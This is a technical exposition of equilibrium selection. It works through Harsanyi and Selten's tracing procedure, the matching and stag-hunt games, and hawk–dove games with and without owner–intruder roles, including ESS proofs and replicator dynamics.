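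The first four steps leave the matching game unchanged, and the fifth does not choose between the two candidates. Both have a payoff of 1, so neither payoff-dominates. A driver who deviates alone loses 1 in either case, so the Nash products are equal and neither risk-dominates. The sixth step averages "everyone left" and "everyone right" into a half-and-half mixture, and the tracing procedure stays there. The mixture is now the only candidate, so it is the solution.

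### How the tracing procedure works

In *The tracing procedure*, Harsanyi (1987) called the method a self-correcting reasoning procedure. It turns a pair of rough guesses about what the players will do into an equilibrium.

1. Each player starts with a prior, a probability for each of the other's strategies.
2. Each player plans the best reply to that prior.
3. A number t then rises from 0 to 1. At each value of t, players evaluate a strategy by adding (1 − t) times its payoff against the prior and t times its payoff against the other player's current plan.
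4. A player whose plan is no longer the best one switches. The switch changes the other player's payoffs too, and so may change when the other would switch.
5. At t = 1 the priors have no weight left. The plans are best replies to each other, which makes them an equilibrium of the original game.

Mitzkewitz suggests thinking of t loosely as time, while van Damme interprets it as the players' confidence in the solution that is taking shape.

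Suppose driver 1 thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that driver 2 will keep left, and driver 2 thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that driver 1 will. Driver 1 therefore plans to keep left and driver 2 to keep right. Under the priors, driver 1's plan is better than the alternative by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and driver 2's by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Against the other driver's actual plan, each plan is worse by 1. Driver 2 therefore switches when t = 0.4(1 − t), at t = 2/7 (about 0.29). Driver 1 would have switched at t = 4/9 (about 0.44), but has no reason to once driver 2 has switched. Both end up on the left because the less confident driver switches first. In this game the procedure leads to (left, left) whenever the two prior probabilities of keeping left add up to more than 1, as here, and to (right, right) whenever they add up to less.

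If they add up to exactly 1, the procedure doesn't lead to a single equilibrium, because both players want to switch at the same moment. Van Damme works through such a case in the stag hunt. One hunter is certain that the second will hunt stag, while the second thinks there is a 50% chance that the first will. Both want to change plans at t = 1/3, and from there paths lead to all three equilibria, including the mixture.

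The matching game is stuck from the start. With priors of one half, both sides of the road are equally good at t = 0, and at every later t the three equilibria are all available. For such cases Harsanyi and Selten have a second version, the logarithmic tracing procedure. If s is the probability with which a player keeps left, it adds to that player's payoff the term

k(1 − t)(log s + log(1 − s))

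where k is a small positive number. The term is a penalty that grows as s approaches 0 or 1. At t = 0 nothing else matters in this game, so both players choose s = 1/2. Half-and-half is still an equilibrium at every later t, so the procedure follows it all the way to t = 1. Letting k go to zero then gives the mixture.

The path becomes unstable early on. Suppose one driver's probability of keeping left rises from 1/2 to 1/2 + δ. To a first approximation, the other's best reply rises by δt/(4k(1 − t)). The disturbance dies out while this is less than δ, but grows once t/(1 − t) exceeds 4k, which happens at t of about 0.04 when k = 0.01. Two new paths branch off at that point, one towards (left, left) and one towards (right, right), and nothing in the payoffs favours either. The procedure stays on the original path, which players who reacted to each other's small deviations would leave.

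The procedure makes the same calculation twice. When it compares (left, left) with (right, right) at the fifth step, each player's prior is 1/2, because a driver who considers every probability of the "left" solution equally likely will plan to keep left in half of the cases. The tracing procedure then reaches the mixture. Since the mixture is neither of the two equilibria being compared, neither risk-dominates the other under Harsanyi and Selten's definition. At the sixth step, the tracing procedure again starts from 1/2 and ends at the mixture, but this time the mixture counts as the solution.

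With more than two players, the original linear version of the tracing procedure can end at an equilibrium that does not survive small mistakes by the players. Cao and Dang (2022), in *A variant of Harsanyi's tracing procedures to select a perfect equilibrium*, construct a version that avoids this problem.

### Each strict equilibrium against the mixture

The mixture would lose if the procedure compared it with either of the equilibria it replaces. Take (left, left) against the mixture, and apply the belief-based definition of risk dominance as in the stag hunt. A driver who assigns probability z to (left, left) being the solution expects the other to keep left with probability

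z + (1 − z)/2 = (1 + z)/2

which is above one half for every z greater than zero. Left is therefore the only best reply to any blend of left and the mixture, however little of the blend is left. Someone who considers all values of z equally likely expects both drivers to keep left for certain. With those priors the tracing procedure begins and ends at (left, left), which therefore risk-dominates the mixture. By the same argument, so does (right, right).

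Each pure equilibrium also risk-dominates the mixture in every symmetric coordination game. If the opponent plays A with probability z and the mixture otherwise, the total probability of A is z + (1 − z)x*. This is above x* whenever z is above zero, so A is the better reply. In the stag hunt, (stag, stag) risk-dominates the mixture even though (hare, hare) risk-dominates (stag, stag).

Payoff dominance can disagree with risk dominance, and Harsanyi and Selten give it priority. In the stag hunt, each player gets 8/3 in the mixture and only 2 in (hare, hare), so the mixture would eliminate (hare, hare) if it were ever a candidate. In the matching game the two criteria agree, since each player gets 1 in either strict equilibrium and 1/2 in the mixture. Harsanyi and Selten therefore select an equilibrium that both rejected candidates beat on both of the theory's criteria. They select it only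 because their theory eliminates the two strict equilibria together before the mixture becomes a candidate.

### A theory that ignores context

The tie follows from Harsanyi and Selten's requirements for a theory of rational play. Van Damme derives their approach from three postulates. The theory must recommend a single strategy to each player, its recommendation must be self-enforcing, and it must apply to every game whatever the setting. Under the last postulate, which Harsanyi and Selten called the assumption of endogenous expectations, the solution may depend only on the mathematical structure of the game.

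Van Damme notes that a symmetric game must then have a symmetric solution. In the matching game, exchanging the players rules out a solution in which one driver keeps left and the other right, but not (left, left). Swapping the names "left" and "right" rules that out too. The swap doesn't change the payoff table, so a theory that uses only the table must give the same answer after it. The swap turns (left, left) into (right, right) and leaves only the half-and-half mixture unchanged.

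Mitzkewitz explains the purpose of such a theory by imagining an expert whom the players consult, possibly without each other's knowledge. The expert has to send them to the same equilibrium. Suppose two people each get 1 if they press the same one of two unlabelled buttons, which each person sees in a random order. If the expert tells both to press the first button, they match half the time. Any other advice does equally well, so the expert can just as well tell them to toss a coin. But if the buttons are red and green, the players get 1 each if the expert tells both to press red, and only 1/2 on average if the expert recommends the coin. The defence of the mixture is therefore strong only when the players share no names for their strategies, and drivers do share them.

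Critics of the symmetry postulate start from the names. In *Risk-Dominant Equilibrium in Quantum Prisoner's Dilemma*, Elgazzar (2024) describes the focal-point method, in which players settle on an equilibrium without communicating because of some feature it has or because of their shared culture. But focal points vary between cultures and situations, and a game may have several or none, so a theory built on them cannot meet Harsanyi and Selten's third postulate.

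The postulate also matters for longer games, because Harsanyi and Selten require a game to have the same solution when it forms the last part of a longer one. Suppose that driver 1 may first choose between a sure payoff of 0.7 and taking the road. Under their theory the road is worth 1/2, so driver 1 should take the 0.7, even though the road is worth 1 in every country with a rule of the road. If driver 1 takes the road anyway, driver 2 must treat this as a mistake and infer nothing from it. Van Damme makes this point about a similar game and contrasts Harsanyi and Selten's approach with the rival one, in which earlier moves are evidence of what a player intends. The rival approach has to allow several solutions to the same game, so that the setting can decide between them. Van Damme considers each approach coherent and leaves the choice to the reader.

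He also reports a theorem by Henk Norde and colleagues (1996) that is a problem for any general rule that discards the mixture or any other equilibrium. One might require that, when some players commit to their parts of a solution, the remaining parts are a solution of the game the other players still face. The only theory that meets this requirement, always gives an answer and lets a lone player maximise their payoff is one that accepts every Nash equilibrium.

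### Two kinds of instability

Game theorists had worried about the stability of mixed equilibria long before 1988. The milder worry is that a player who expects the other to mix loses nothing by doing something else, and so has no positive reason to stick to the prescribed probabilities. Harsanyi (1973), in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*, answered it with the independent payoff disturbances that came up in the stag hunt. Suppose each driver's taste for keeping left adds between −0.1 and 0.1 to the payoff from doing so, with all values equally likely. If others keep left half the time, each driver strictly prefers the side that suits this taste, so half the drivers keep left without anyone choosing at random.

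The more serious worry is that when a few players depart from the mixture, others gain a reason to depart in the same direction, and private tastes do not prevent this. Suppose 51 per cent of drivers keep left. Left then has an advantage of 0.02, so everyone whose taste for the right is weaker than that also keeps left, and the share on the left rises to 60 per cent. The advantage of left is now 0.2, which is greater than anyone's taste for the right, so everybody keeps left. In this example Harsanyi's argument explains why the mixture is an equilibrium that people could follow, but not why a population would stay near it.

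The evolutionary objection to the mixture rests on this second worry. Gilboa and Matsui discuss a game with two pure equilibria and a mixed one. If behaviour drifts towards one of the pure equilibria and people notice, they are likely to follow, so the mixture is unlikely to last. Most economists seem to share this view. According to McLennan, they generally reject plainly unstable equilibria, such as the mixed equilibrium of the battle of the sexes, a coordination game in which the players prefer different equilibria.

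Drift of this kind is hard to avoid. If 100 drivers each toss a coin, they split exactly 50–50 only about 8 per cent of the time, and otherwise one side has a majority. Under the replicator dynamics,

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2x − 1)

a share of 51 per cent on the left grows to 99 per cent in about 11 units of time. If the initial majority is ten times smaller, at 50.1 per cent, that takes fewer than 5 units longer.

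This objection assumes that people play repeatedly and can respond to what others have done. Two strangers who meet once have no majority to follow. The evolutionary argument gives them no basis for choosing a side, since it predicts only that one side will win and leaves which one to chance. Van Damme (1991), in *Refinements of Nash equilibrium*, similarly distinguishes biologists' view of an equilibrium as the outcome of natural selection from the view in the theory of rational play, where it results from the players' reasoning. He adds that learning and evolution may matter more than reasoning in economic situations. On a real road they clearly do, since drivers can see which side the others use.

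### How narrow the case is

Among symmetric coordination games with two strategies, Harsanyi and Selten's solution is the mixture in essentially one game. A tie in risk requires a − c = d − b, or equivalently x* = 1/2, and a tie in payoff requires a = d. Together they imply b = c, so the payoff table is that of the matching game, up to the unit and zero point of payoff. These are also exactly the tables that stay the same when the strategies exchange names, so a tie in both risk and payoff always reflects this symmetry.

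A tiny change in the payoffs is enough to move the solution from the mixture to a strict equilibrium. If meeting on the left pays 1.01 instead of 1, payoff dominance selects (left, left), and the solution's payoff jumps from 0.5 to 1.01. If instead c rises from 0 to 0.01, the payoffs at the two strict equilibria are still equal, but (right, right) becomes risk-dominant and is the solution. Under either change, left and right both remain ESSs, and the dividing line between their basins moves by only about a quarter of a percentage point. Van Damme describes similar jumps in the theory's applications to bargaining and job-market signalling. In the signalling case, the jump occurs where a different step of the procedure starts to determine the solution.

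Some authors select the mixture in many more games than Harsanyi and Selten do. For ordinary, non-quantum games, Elgazzar calls the equilibrium with the larger Nash product risk-dominant, and the mixture risk-dominant if the products are equal. Elgazzar acknowledges that Harsanyi and Selten give payoff dominance absolute priority, but sets that criterion aside. Elgazzar's rule therefore selects the mixture in every symmetric coordination game with x* = 1/2, however unequal the payoffs of the two strict equilibria. Mitzkewitz also selects the mixture when the Nash products are equal, but only if neither strict equilibrium payoff-dominates the other.

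The difference shows in a stag hunt from the family that Elgazzar studies, with a = 1, b = −0.5, c = 0.5 and d = 0. A player who deviates alone loses 0.5 at either strict equilibrium, so the Nash products are equal. Harsanyi and Selten's solution is (A, A), which gives each player 1. Elgazzar's rule selects the half-and-half mixture, which gives each player 0.25. Dropping payoff dominance is defensible, and Harsanyi did so himself in 1995, but "risk-dominant" is the wrong name for the result. In Harsanyi and Selten's terms, neither strict equilibrium risk-dominates the other, because their Nash products are equal, and both risk-dominate the mixture.

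## Hawk–dove in a single population: both criteria choose the mixture

Harsanyi and Selten's procedure also selects the mixture in the hawk–dove game, where, unlike in the matching game, the mixture is evolutionarily stable. Maynard Smith and Price introduced the game to model fights between animals. Two animals compete for a prize worth V. A hawk (strategy A) escalates the conflict, while a dove (strategy B) displays and retreats if the opponent escalates. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning the prize or suffering an injury that lowers its payoff by C, so each expects (V − C)/2. A hawk takes the whole prize from a dove, and two doves get V/2 each on average. The game has a mixed equilibrium only when C is greater than V. With V = 2 and C = 6, the payoffs are as follows.

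| | Other plays hawk | Other plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| You play hawk | −2 | 2 |
| You play dove | 0 | 1 |

Dove is the best reply to hawk (0 > −2) and hawk is the best reply to dove (2 > 1), so this is an anti-coordination game. The incentive function is

w(x) = (V − Cx)/2 = 1 − 3x

which is zero at x* = V/C = 1/3. At the mixture a hawk expects (1/3)(−2) + (2/3)(2) = 2/3, and a dove expects (2/3)(1) = 2/3.

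In an all-dove population, everyone earns 1. A population with a hawk share of x earns 1 − 3x² on average, so hawks make the population worse off. But a lone hawk among doves earns 2, so natural selection doesn't keep hawks out.

### The mixture against any invader

Let u(s, m) be the payoff to an animal that plays hawk with probability s against one that does so with probability m. Moving probability from dove to hawk gains w(m) per unit, so

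u(s, m) = u(0, m) + s·w(m)

The proof that x* is an ESS takes four steps.

1. Against the mixture, w(x*) = 0, so every strategy earns the same and Maynard Smith's second condition has to decide.
2. The second condition compares x* and an invader y when each meets y. The advantage of x* is u(x*, y) − u(y, y) = (x* − y)w(y).
3. Since V = Cx*, the incentive function can be written as w(y) = (C/2)(x* − y).
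4. The advantage is therefore (C/2)(x* − y)², which is positive for every y other than x*.

In the example, the mixture's advantage is 3(1/3 − y)². If the invaders are pure hawks, the mixture loses 2/3 on average against a hawk, while two hawks lose 2 each, so the advantage is 4/3. If they are pure doves, the mixture earns 4/3 on average against a dove, while two doves earn 1 each, so the advantage is 1/3.

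A worked solution in the University of Helsinki's *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (2013) gives the same result for general payoffs, with (b − d + c − a) in place of C/2. This factor is the negative of the slope of w. It is 3 in hawk–dove and −3 in the stag hunt, where invaders have the advantage.

*State-Robust Nash Predictions In Population Games* (2026) applies another test, which requires the mixture to remain a best reply when the population is slightly away from it. The hawk–dove mixture fails. Suppose animals play hawk 40 per cent of the time. A pure dove then earns 0.6, the mixture 0.53, and the average member of the population 0.52. The mixture does better than the population, as an ESS must, but dove does better still. The paper notes that this does not contradict evolutionary stability. The high payoff to doves brings the hawk share back down. The test also can't separate stable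 mixtures from unstable ones, because whether w slopes up or down, one pure strategy beats the mixture as soon as the population moves off it.

### How a population gets there

If every animal is a pure hawk or a pure dove, the replicator equation is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 3x)

As in any anti-coordination game, every population that contains both types moves to the mixture. A few hawks among doves grow at a rate of 1, and a few doves among hawks at a rate of 2. Close to the mixture, the gap between x and 1/3 halves in about one unit of time, the same time a gap takes to double in the stag hunt.

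Cressman and Apaloo give a proof that works for any number of strategies and connects this movement to the ESS condition. For two strategies, it uses the function

P(x) = x^(x*) (1 − x)^(1 − x*)

which is zero at both ends and has its only peak at x*. Along any path of the replicator equation, P grows at a proportional rate of u(x*, x) − u(x, x). That is the advantage of the mixture over an invader whose hawk probability equals the population's current hawk share, here 3(1/3 − x)². So P always rises until the population reaches the peak, and the inequality that keeps invaders out is also the one that draws in every mixed starting point.

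### Animals that mix and populations that are mixed

A hawk share of one third can come about in two ways. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* explains that a third of the animals may be born hawks and the rest doves, or all the animals may be genetically identical and play hawk a third of the time. Orzack, Hines and Gomulkiewicz (2005) point out in *The Evolution of Strategy Variation* that some ESS models predict only the mixture in the population as a whole, although biologists widely read them as predictions about individuals.

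The two populations respond differently when payoffs change, because selection acts only on differences between animals. Under the replicator equation, the average probability of playing hawk changes at a rate equal to w times the variance of that probability across the population. At the mixture, the variance is 2/9 in a population of pure hawks and doves and zero in a population of identical mixers. If the prize rises from 2 to 3, the equilibrium moves from 1/3 to 1/2. The pure types begin to adjust at once, whereas the mixers keep playing hawk a third of the time until mutation introduces a different strategy.

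For the same reason, a population of mixers gets rid of intruders slowly. If a small share ε of pure hawks enters, it shrinks according to

dε/dt = −(4/3)ε²(1 − ε)

because hawks do worse than mixers only in contests with each other. It takes about 75 units of time for their share to fall from 1 per cent to half a per cent. Hare hunters among stag hunters need about 0.7 units for the same fall.

When pure hawks, pure doves and mixers live together, any combination is an equilibrium as long as animals play hawk a third of the time overall. One example is 10 per cent hawks, 20 per cent doves and 70 per cent mixers. These equilibria form a line that runs from a population of mixers alone to one with no mixers. *Evolutionary games* (2018) gives the corresponding result for any set of mixed strategies. In hawk–dove, all the strategies present at the start remain indefinitely, whereas in the stag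 hunt only one pure strategy is left in the end.

Selection doesn't move a population along the line, but whenever the population is off it, the mixers' share grows at a proportional rate of 3(1/3 − x)², where x is the overall frequency of hawk play. This rate is the advantage from the ESS proof, and it is positive whether there is too much hawk play or too little.

Bergstrom and Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Pure versus mixed strategists*, tested whether repeated small disturbances would eventually leave only mixers in finite populations, where births and deaths are partly a matter of luck. They found that mixers were favoured but not certain to take over. Nunn, Ortgiese and Rogers (2026), in *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games*, explain why. Luck also pushes the population along the line, and as the population grows, this effect and the gain to mixers weaken in the same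 proportion. For a game in which the loss from an injury is twice the value of the prize, their formula gives mixers about a 50 per cent chance of taking over from a start with equal numbers of the three types, compared with one third without selection. Even with selection, the chance doesn't approach certainty however large the population is.

### Why Harsanyi and Selten find a tie

Two players in a single contest have two strict equilibria, (Hawk, Dove) and (Dove, Hawk). In either one, the hawk would lose b − d = V/2 by switching to dove, and the dove would lose c − a = (C − V)/2 by switching to hawk. The Nash product of both equilibria is therefore

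V(C − V)/4

which is 2 in the example. Neither equilibrium payoff-dominates the other, since the hawk gets 2 and the dove gets 0 in each, and the players disagree about which is better.

In the matching game, the two pure equilibria tied in both payoff and risk only when the payoff table was perfectly balanced. In hawk–dove, they tie whenever V is below C, because exchanging the players turns one equilibrium into the other and leaves the game unchanged. Changing V or C alters both Nash products by the same amount. The symmetry axiom behind risk dominance applies to this case.

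Harsanyi and Selten's solution to a symmetric game has to be symmetric, and an anti-coordination game has only one symmetric equilibrium, the mixture, so their theory selects it without comparing risks. The mixture pays each player 2/3, while the strict equilibria pay an average of 1, because two mixers fight in one contest out of nine. Each strict equilibrium also risk-dominates the mixture, as in the matching game. For example, a player who thinks the solution is either (Hawk, Dove) or the mixture has a unique best reply in every blend of the two, which is the strategy that (Hawk, Dove) prescribes. Elgazzar, who calls the game chicken, nevertheless describes the mixture as risk-dominant here too.

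The tie disappears as soon as the players differ. If the prize is worth 2.1 to player 1 and 2 to player 2, the Nash products are 2.1 for (Hawk, Dove) and 1.95 for (Dove, Hawk), so the solution switches from the mixture to (Hawk, Dove).

*Equilibrium Selection in Hawk–Dove Games* (2023) examines a larger game of this kind, an auction in which two suppliers with unequal capacities bid to meet a fixed demand, as in an electricity market. The higher bid sets the price for both, and the lower bidder sells its full capacity, so each supplier would like the other to be the "dove" that bids high. When the priors make all bids equally likely and demand is low or intermediate, the tracing procedure selects the equilibrium in which the larger supplier bids the maximum. The larger supplier loses less by bidding high because it can sell more after its rival has sold its full capacity.

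In the paper, the suppliers undercut each other in cycles when demand is high, and the procedure selects no equilibrium. That result depends on following only pure bids. Van Damme reports a proof by Herings that some path from the priors to an equilibrium always exists if mixtures are allowed.

### Tracing the path from one half

Since the two strict equilibria tie, the last step of Harsanyi and Selten's procedure averages them. Each player is a hawk in one and a dove in the other, so the average gives each player a prior probability of one half of playing hawk. The tracing procedure then raises t, the weight on the players' actual plans, from 0 to 1.

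Against the prior, hawk earns (−2 + 2)/2 = 0 and dove earns (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2. Both players therefore start by planning to play dove. As t rises, each takes more account of the other's plan, and against a dove it pays to be a hawk. With the other planning dove, the payoffs at t are

- hawk: (1 − t) × 0 + t × 2 = 2t
- dove: (1 − t) × 1/2 + t × 1 = (1 + t)/2

They are equal at t = 1/3. Both players want to switch at that moment, but if one switches, the other no longer wants to. The path splits into three. On one branch player 1 becomes the hawk, on another player 2 does, and on the third both begin to mix, playing hawk with probability

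1/2 − 1/(6t)

This probability is 0 at t = 1/3, 1/6 at t = 1/2 and 1/3 at t = 1. The simple (linear) procedure gives no reason to follow one branch over another.

The logarithmic version does, because its penalty on extreme probabilities rounds off the corner. With the penalty constant k set to 0.01, both players begin by playing hawk about 2 per cent of the time. This probability rises to about 8 per cent at t = 1/3 and one third at t = 1. The players' probabilities stay equal throughout because the starting point is unique, and therefore symmetric, and at each t there is only one probability that both can share in equilibrium, since more hawk play by the opponent always makes hawk less attractive. The procedure cannot leave this symmetric path for one that favours a particular player.

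The prior is different when the procedure compares the two strict equilibria for risk dominance. A player who regards all probabilities of (Hawk, Dove) as equally likely plans to play hawk in a third of the cases. This prior is already the mixture, so the tracing procedure ends there and neither strict equilibrium risk-dominates the other.

### Resistance to invasion and symmetry

The logarithmic path has a counterpart in populations, which makes it possible to compare the two arguments directly. Hofbauer, in *Equilibrium Selection*, sets Harsanyi's logarithmic games, in a form without priors, beside a population in which selection acts while individuals also change strategy at random at a rate ε. With two strategies, the population is at rest when

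x(1 − x)w(x) + ε(1 − 2x) = 0

and dividing by x(1 − x) gives the equilibrium condition of the logarithmic game. Both paths start at one half when ε is very large and lead to an equilibrium of the original game as ε falls to zero.

In hawk–dove, the hawk share along this path is 0.37 at ε = 0.1 and 1/3 in the limit. At every ε it is the only rest point, and the population returns to it after a disturbance. In the matching game the path stays at one half for every ε, but once ε is below 1/4, a population that leaves one half moves further away. A population therefore stays on the path only in hawk–dove, where w slopes downward, although a theory that respects symmetry must follow it in both games. The ESS calculation depends on the slope of w, but Harsanyi and Selten's solution would be the same with the slope reversed, as long as the two strict equilibria were still symmetric to each other.

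Both arguments assume that nothing distinguishes the contestants. Animals drawn from one population cannot reliably play (Hawk, Dove) unless they share some cue to who should be the hawk, such as which arrived first.

### The inequality as a majority test

The risk-dominance inequality is misleading for this payoff table. Since a + b = −2 + 2 = 0 and c + d = 0 + 1 = 1, dove is the better reply to an opponent who plays hawk and dove with equal probability. But everyone playing dove is not an equilibrium, because any player would gain 1 by switching to hawk.

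The inequality does show that doves are in the majority at the mixture. In terms of V and C, a + b > c + d reduces to V > C/2, which means that the hawk share at the mixture, V/C, is above one half. If the prize V rises from 2 to 4, the payoffs become a = −1, b = 4, c = 0 and d = 2. Then a + b = 3 exceeds c + d = 2, so the inequality favours hawk, and the hawk share at the mixture is 2/3.

Tarnita, Antal and Nowak (2009), in *Mutation–selection equilibrium in games with mixed strategies*, call a + b > c + d the usual risk-dominance condition for any two-strategy game. They study large, finite populations in which payoffs have a small effect on reproduction and each mutant adopts a mixed strategy chosen at random. They prove that pure A is more common than pure B in these populations exactly when the inequality holds, just as when mutants can only be A or B.

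But a mixed strategy can be more common than either pure strategy. With V = 2 and C = 6, their formula gives (1 − μ/4)/3 as the most common hawk probability, where μ is the population size times the mutation rate. When mutation is very rare, this is 1/3, the ESS, even though the inequality favours dove over hawk. It falls as mutation becomes more frequent, and once μ reaches 4, pure dove is the most common strategy. Frequent mutation keeps the population spread over all hawk probabilities, so the average opponent plays hawk about half the time, and dove is the best reply.

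### Fronts that move into both pure states

In the stag hunt, the sign of w(1/2) decides whether stag hunters or hare hunters advance when the two groups live side by side. Hofbauer's theorem about such fronts covers coordination games, in which both pure states are stable. Hawk–dove needs a separate calculation, but the equation has the same form. With y now standing for position and D for the speed of wandering,

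∂x/∂t = D ∂²x/∂y² + x(1 − x)(1 − 3x)

*A Finite Population Destroys a Traveling Wave in Spatial Replicator Dynamics* (2020) derives this kind of equation from a model of individuals on a grid. The derivation justifies adding the diffusion term to the replicator equation when the population is very large.

Suppose that a few hawks appear in a region of doves. While they are rare, their number grows like e^t, and wandering spreads them out in a bell curve. At a distance y from where they started, their density is roughly proportional to

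e^(t − y²/(4Dt))

The exponent is zero at y = 2√D × t. Beyond that distance hawks are still vanishingly rare, and within it they have become common enough for the population to approach the mixture. The front therefore moves into dove territory at a speed of 2√D. A few doves in a region of hawks multiply at a rate of 2 instead of 1, and the same calculation gives a speed of 2√(2D), or about 2.83√D. For general payoffs the speeds are

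- into all-dove: 2√(D(b − d))
- into all-hawk: 2√(D(c − a))

Both are real numbers above zero in every anti-coordination game, so the mixture advances into both pure states whatever the sign of w(1/2).

If a region of hawks borders a region of doves, a mixed zone opens between them and spreads in both directions. With D = 1, the zone widens by about 4.8 units of distance per unit of time, compared with 0.41 for the hare hunters' advance in the stag hunt. Unlike stag hunters, the invaders do not need a large initial territory, because a hawk does best when it is the only one.

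## Hawk–dove between owners and intruders: the criteria part again

In the single-population hawk–dove game, the two contestants are indistinguishable. In real contests, one animal often holds the territory and the other has just arrived, and each knows which it is. Once animals can act on that knowledge, the mixed equilibrium is no longer an ESS. Harsanyi and Selten's theory still selects it unless owners and intruders have different payoffs.

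### A plan for each role

Suppose every contest is between an owner and an intruder, and each animal is in each role half the time. The prize still adds 2 to an animal's payoff, and an injury still subtracts 6. Each animal now has a plan (p, q) and plays hawk with probability p as an owner and q as an intruder. Any animal can adopt any plan, so the game between plans is symmetric and Maynard Smith's two conditions still apply.

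The old mixture is the plan (1/3, 1/3). Biologists call the plan (1, 0), "Hawk if owner, Dove if intruder", Bourgeois. When two Bourgeois animals meet, the owner keeps the prize and the intruder leaves, so each earns (2 + 0)/2 = 1 on average over the two roles. An animal that plays the mixture against Bourgeois faces a dove when it is the owner and expects (1/3)(2) + (2/3)(1) = 4/3. When it is the intruder, it faces a hawk and expects (1/3)(−2) = −2/3, so its average over the two roles is 1/3.

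| | Against the mixture | Against Bourgeois |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff of the mixture | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Payoff of Bourgeois | 2/3 | 1 |

Bourgeois and the mixture earn the same against the mixture, so Maynard Smith's second condition determines whether Bourgeois can invade. It can, because the mixture earns less against Bourgeois than Bourgeois earns against itself.

For an arbitrary invader (p, q), the mixture's advantage in meetings with the invader is

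3(1/3 − p)(1/3 − q)

If animals ignore their roles, p equals q and this expression becomes the square that made the mixture an ESS in a single population. If they use their roles, the expression is negative whenever the invader is more hawkish than the mixture in one role and less hawkish in the other.

In any symmetric two-strategy game with a mixture x*, the mixture's advantage over an invader is −s(x* − p)(x* − q), where s is the slope of w. Some choice of p and q makes this negative whether s is positive or negative, so the sign of s determines which invaders succeed but not whether the mixture is stable. In hawk–dove, the successful invaders have p and q on opposite sides of x*, and in the stag hunt they have both on the same side.

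### Selten's theorem

In *A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts* (1980), Selten proved that an ESS must be pure if the two opponents always have different roles. The result holds even when animals have incomplete information about the opponent's role.

When both animals know their roles, the proof is short. Lecture notes from the University of Helsinki give it in full.

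1. Suppose that (p, q) is an ESS but not a strict equilibrium. Then in one role, say that of intruder, some other probability q′ earns just as much against owners who play p.
2. Let a few mutants play (p, q′). They earn the same as residents against residents, so the second condition requires residents to earn more than mutants against mutants.
3. When two mutants meet, one of them is the owner and plays p, exactly as a resident owner would. The mutant intruder therefore earns what it would earn against a resident, which is also what a resident intruder would earn. The payoffs tie again, and the second condition fails.

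So every ESS is strict, and therefore pure. Conversely, every strict equilibrium is an ESS, as in games without roles.

In a single population, hawks stay rare because they do badly when they meet each other. A mutant that is more hawkish only as an intruder never meets another intruder, so its extra aggression does not lower its payoff as mutants become more common. The theorem covers mixtures in all games with separate roles, not just those in which two hawks do badly together. Schlag (1994), in *Evolution in Partnership Games, an Equivalence Result*, notes that ESSs and strict equilibria also coincide when the two roles belong to separate populations.

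### Conventions about ownership

Hawk–dove with roles has two strict equilibria whenever V is below C: Bourgeois and its reverse, "Dove if owner, Hawk if intruder", which the Helsinki notes call the Paradoxical strategy. Their example of it, from Maynard Smith, is the social spider *Oecibus civitas*, which lives in groups but has separate webs. A spider driven from its hole runs into another web, whose owner runs off into a third, and so on. Bourgeois is much more common in nature. The notes compare the roles to a contract made before the game, because the cue only has to be visible to both animals and need not have anything to do with which would win.

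Maynard Smith (1989), in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, summed up the idea as follows: settling a contest by a discernible asymmetry, without fighting, is evolutionarily stable. Parker and Rubenstein, in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, point out that such a convention is stable only if fighting would be damaging enough, even though animals that follow the convention normally never fight. In hawk–dove the condition is C > V. If C were smaller than V, intruders would do better to fight, and hawk would be the ESS in both roles.

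Animals may have to spend time or energy finding out which role they are in. The Helsinki notes work out when checking roles is still stable. Suppose that checking lowers an animal's payoff by γ per contest. Two animals that check and follow the convention then earn 1 − γ each. An animal that doesn't check does best against them by always playing dove, which earns 1/2. Checking is therefore stable if γ is less than 1/2, a quarter of the value of the prize.

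Economists have a related idea, the correlated equilibrium, in which an outside signal recommends a strategy to each player and neither gains by ignoring the recommendation. In the example, ownership is the signal. *Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria Are the Distributions of the ESS's* shows that when roles don't affect payoffs, the ESSs of Selten's model produce exactly the strict and symmetric correlated equilibria of the underlying game.

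### Two populations

Owners and intruders can also be separate populations, such as two species that compete for the same holes. Let x be the share of hawks among owners and y the share among intruders. Each side's payoffs depend only on what the other side does, so the replicator equations are

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 3y)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − 3x)

Suppose that x is above 1/3 by a small amount u, and y by a small amount v. To a first approximation,

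du/dt = −(2/3)v and dv/dt = −(2/3)u

Adding the two equations shows that u + v shrinks at a rate of 2/3, and subtracting them shows that u − v grows at the same rate. The eigenvalues are therefore −2/3 and 2/3, so the mixture is a saddle, a rest point that attracts populations from some directions and repels them in others. If both sides become more hawkish by the same amount, they return to 1/3 just as a single population does. If one side becomes more hawkish than the other, the difference doubles in about one unit of time.

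The direction is the same further from the mixture. The difference between the two sides' log-odds of playing hawk, log(x/(1 − x)) − log(y/(1 − y)), changes at a rate of 3(x − y). The side that starts with more hawks therefore pulls further ahead until it consists only of hawks and the other only of doves. Populations converge to the mixture only if both sides start with exactly equal shares of hawks.

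Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2021) prove in *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games* that two populations reach one of the pure conventions from almost any start if a strategy's share rises exactly when it earns more than the alternative, so the result isn't limited to the replicator equation. Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011) found the same pattern in the laboratory in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, where play within a single population converged to the mixture and play between two populations moved towards a pure equilibrium.

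One can go from the single population to the pair by changing who meets whom. Let each animal have a share κ of its contests with the other population and the rest with its own. For owners, hawk then pays more than dove by

1 − 3[(1 − κ)x + κy]

and the expression for intruders has x and y exchanged. The eigenvalues at the mixture become −2/3 and −(2/3)(1 − 2κ). The mixture is stable if animals meet their own population more than half the time, and a saddle if they meet the other population more than half the time. So the ESS of the previous section doesn't disappear the moment some contests have roles. It disappears when most of them do.

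### Equal roles and unequal roles

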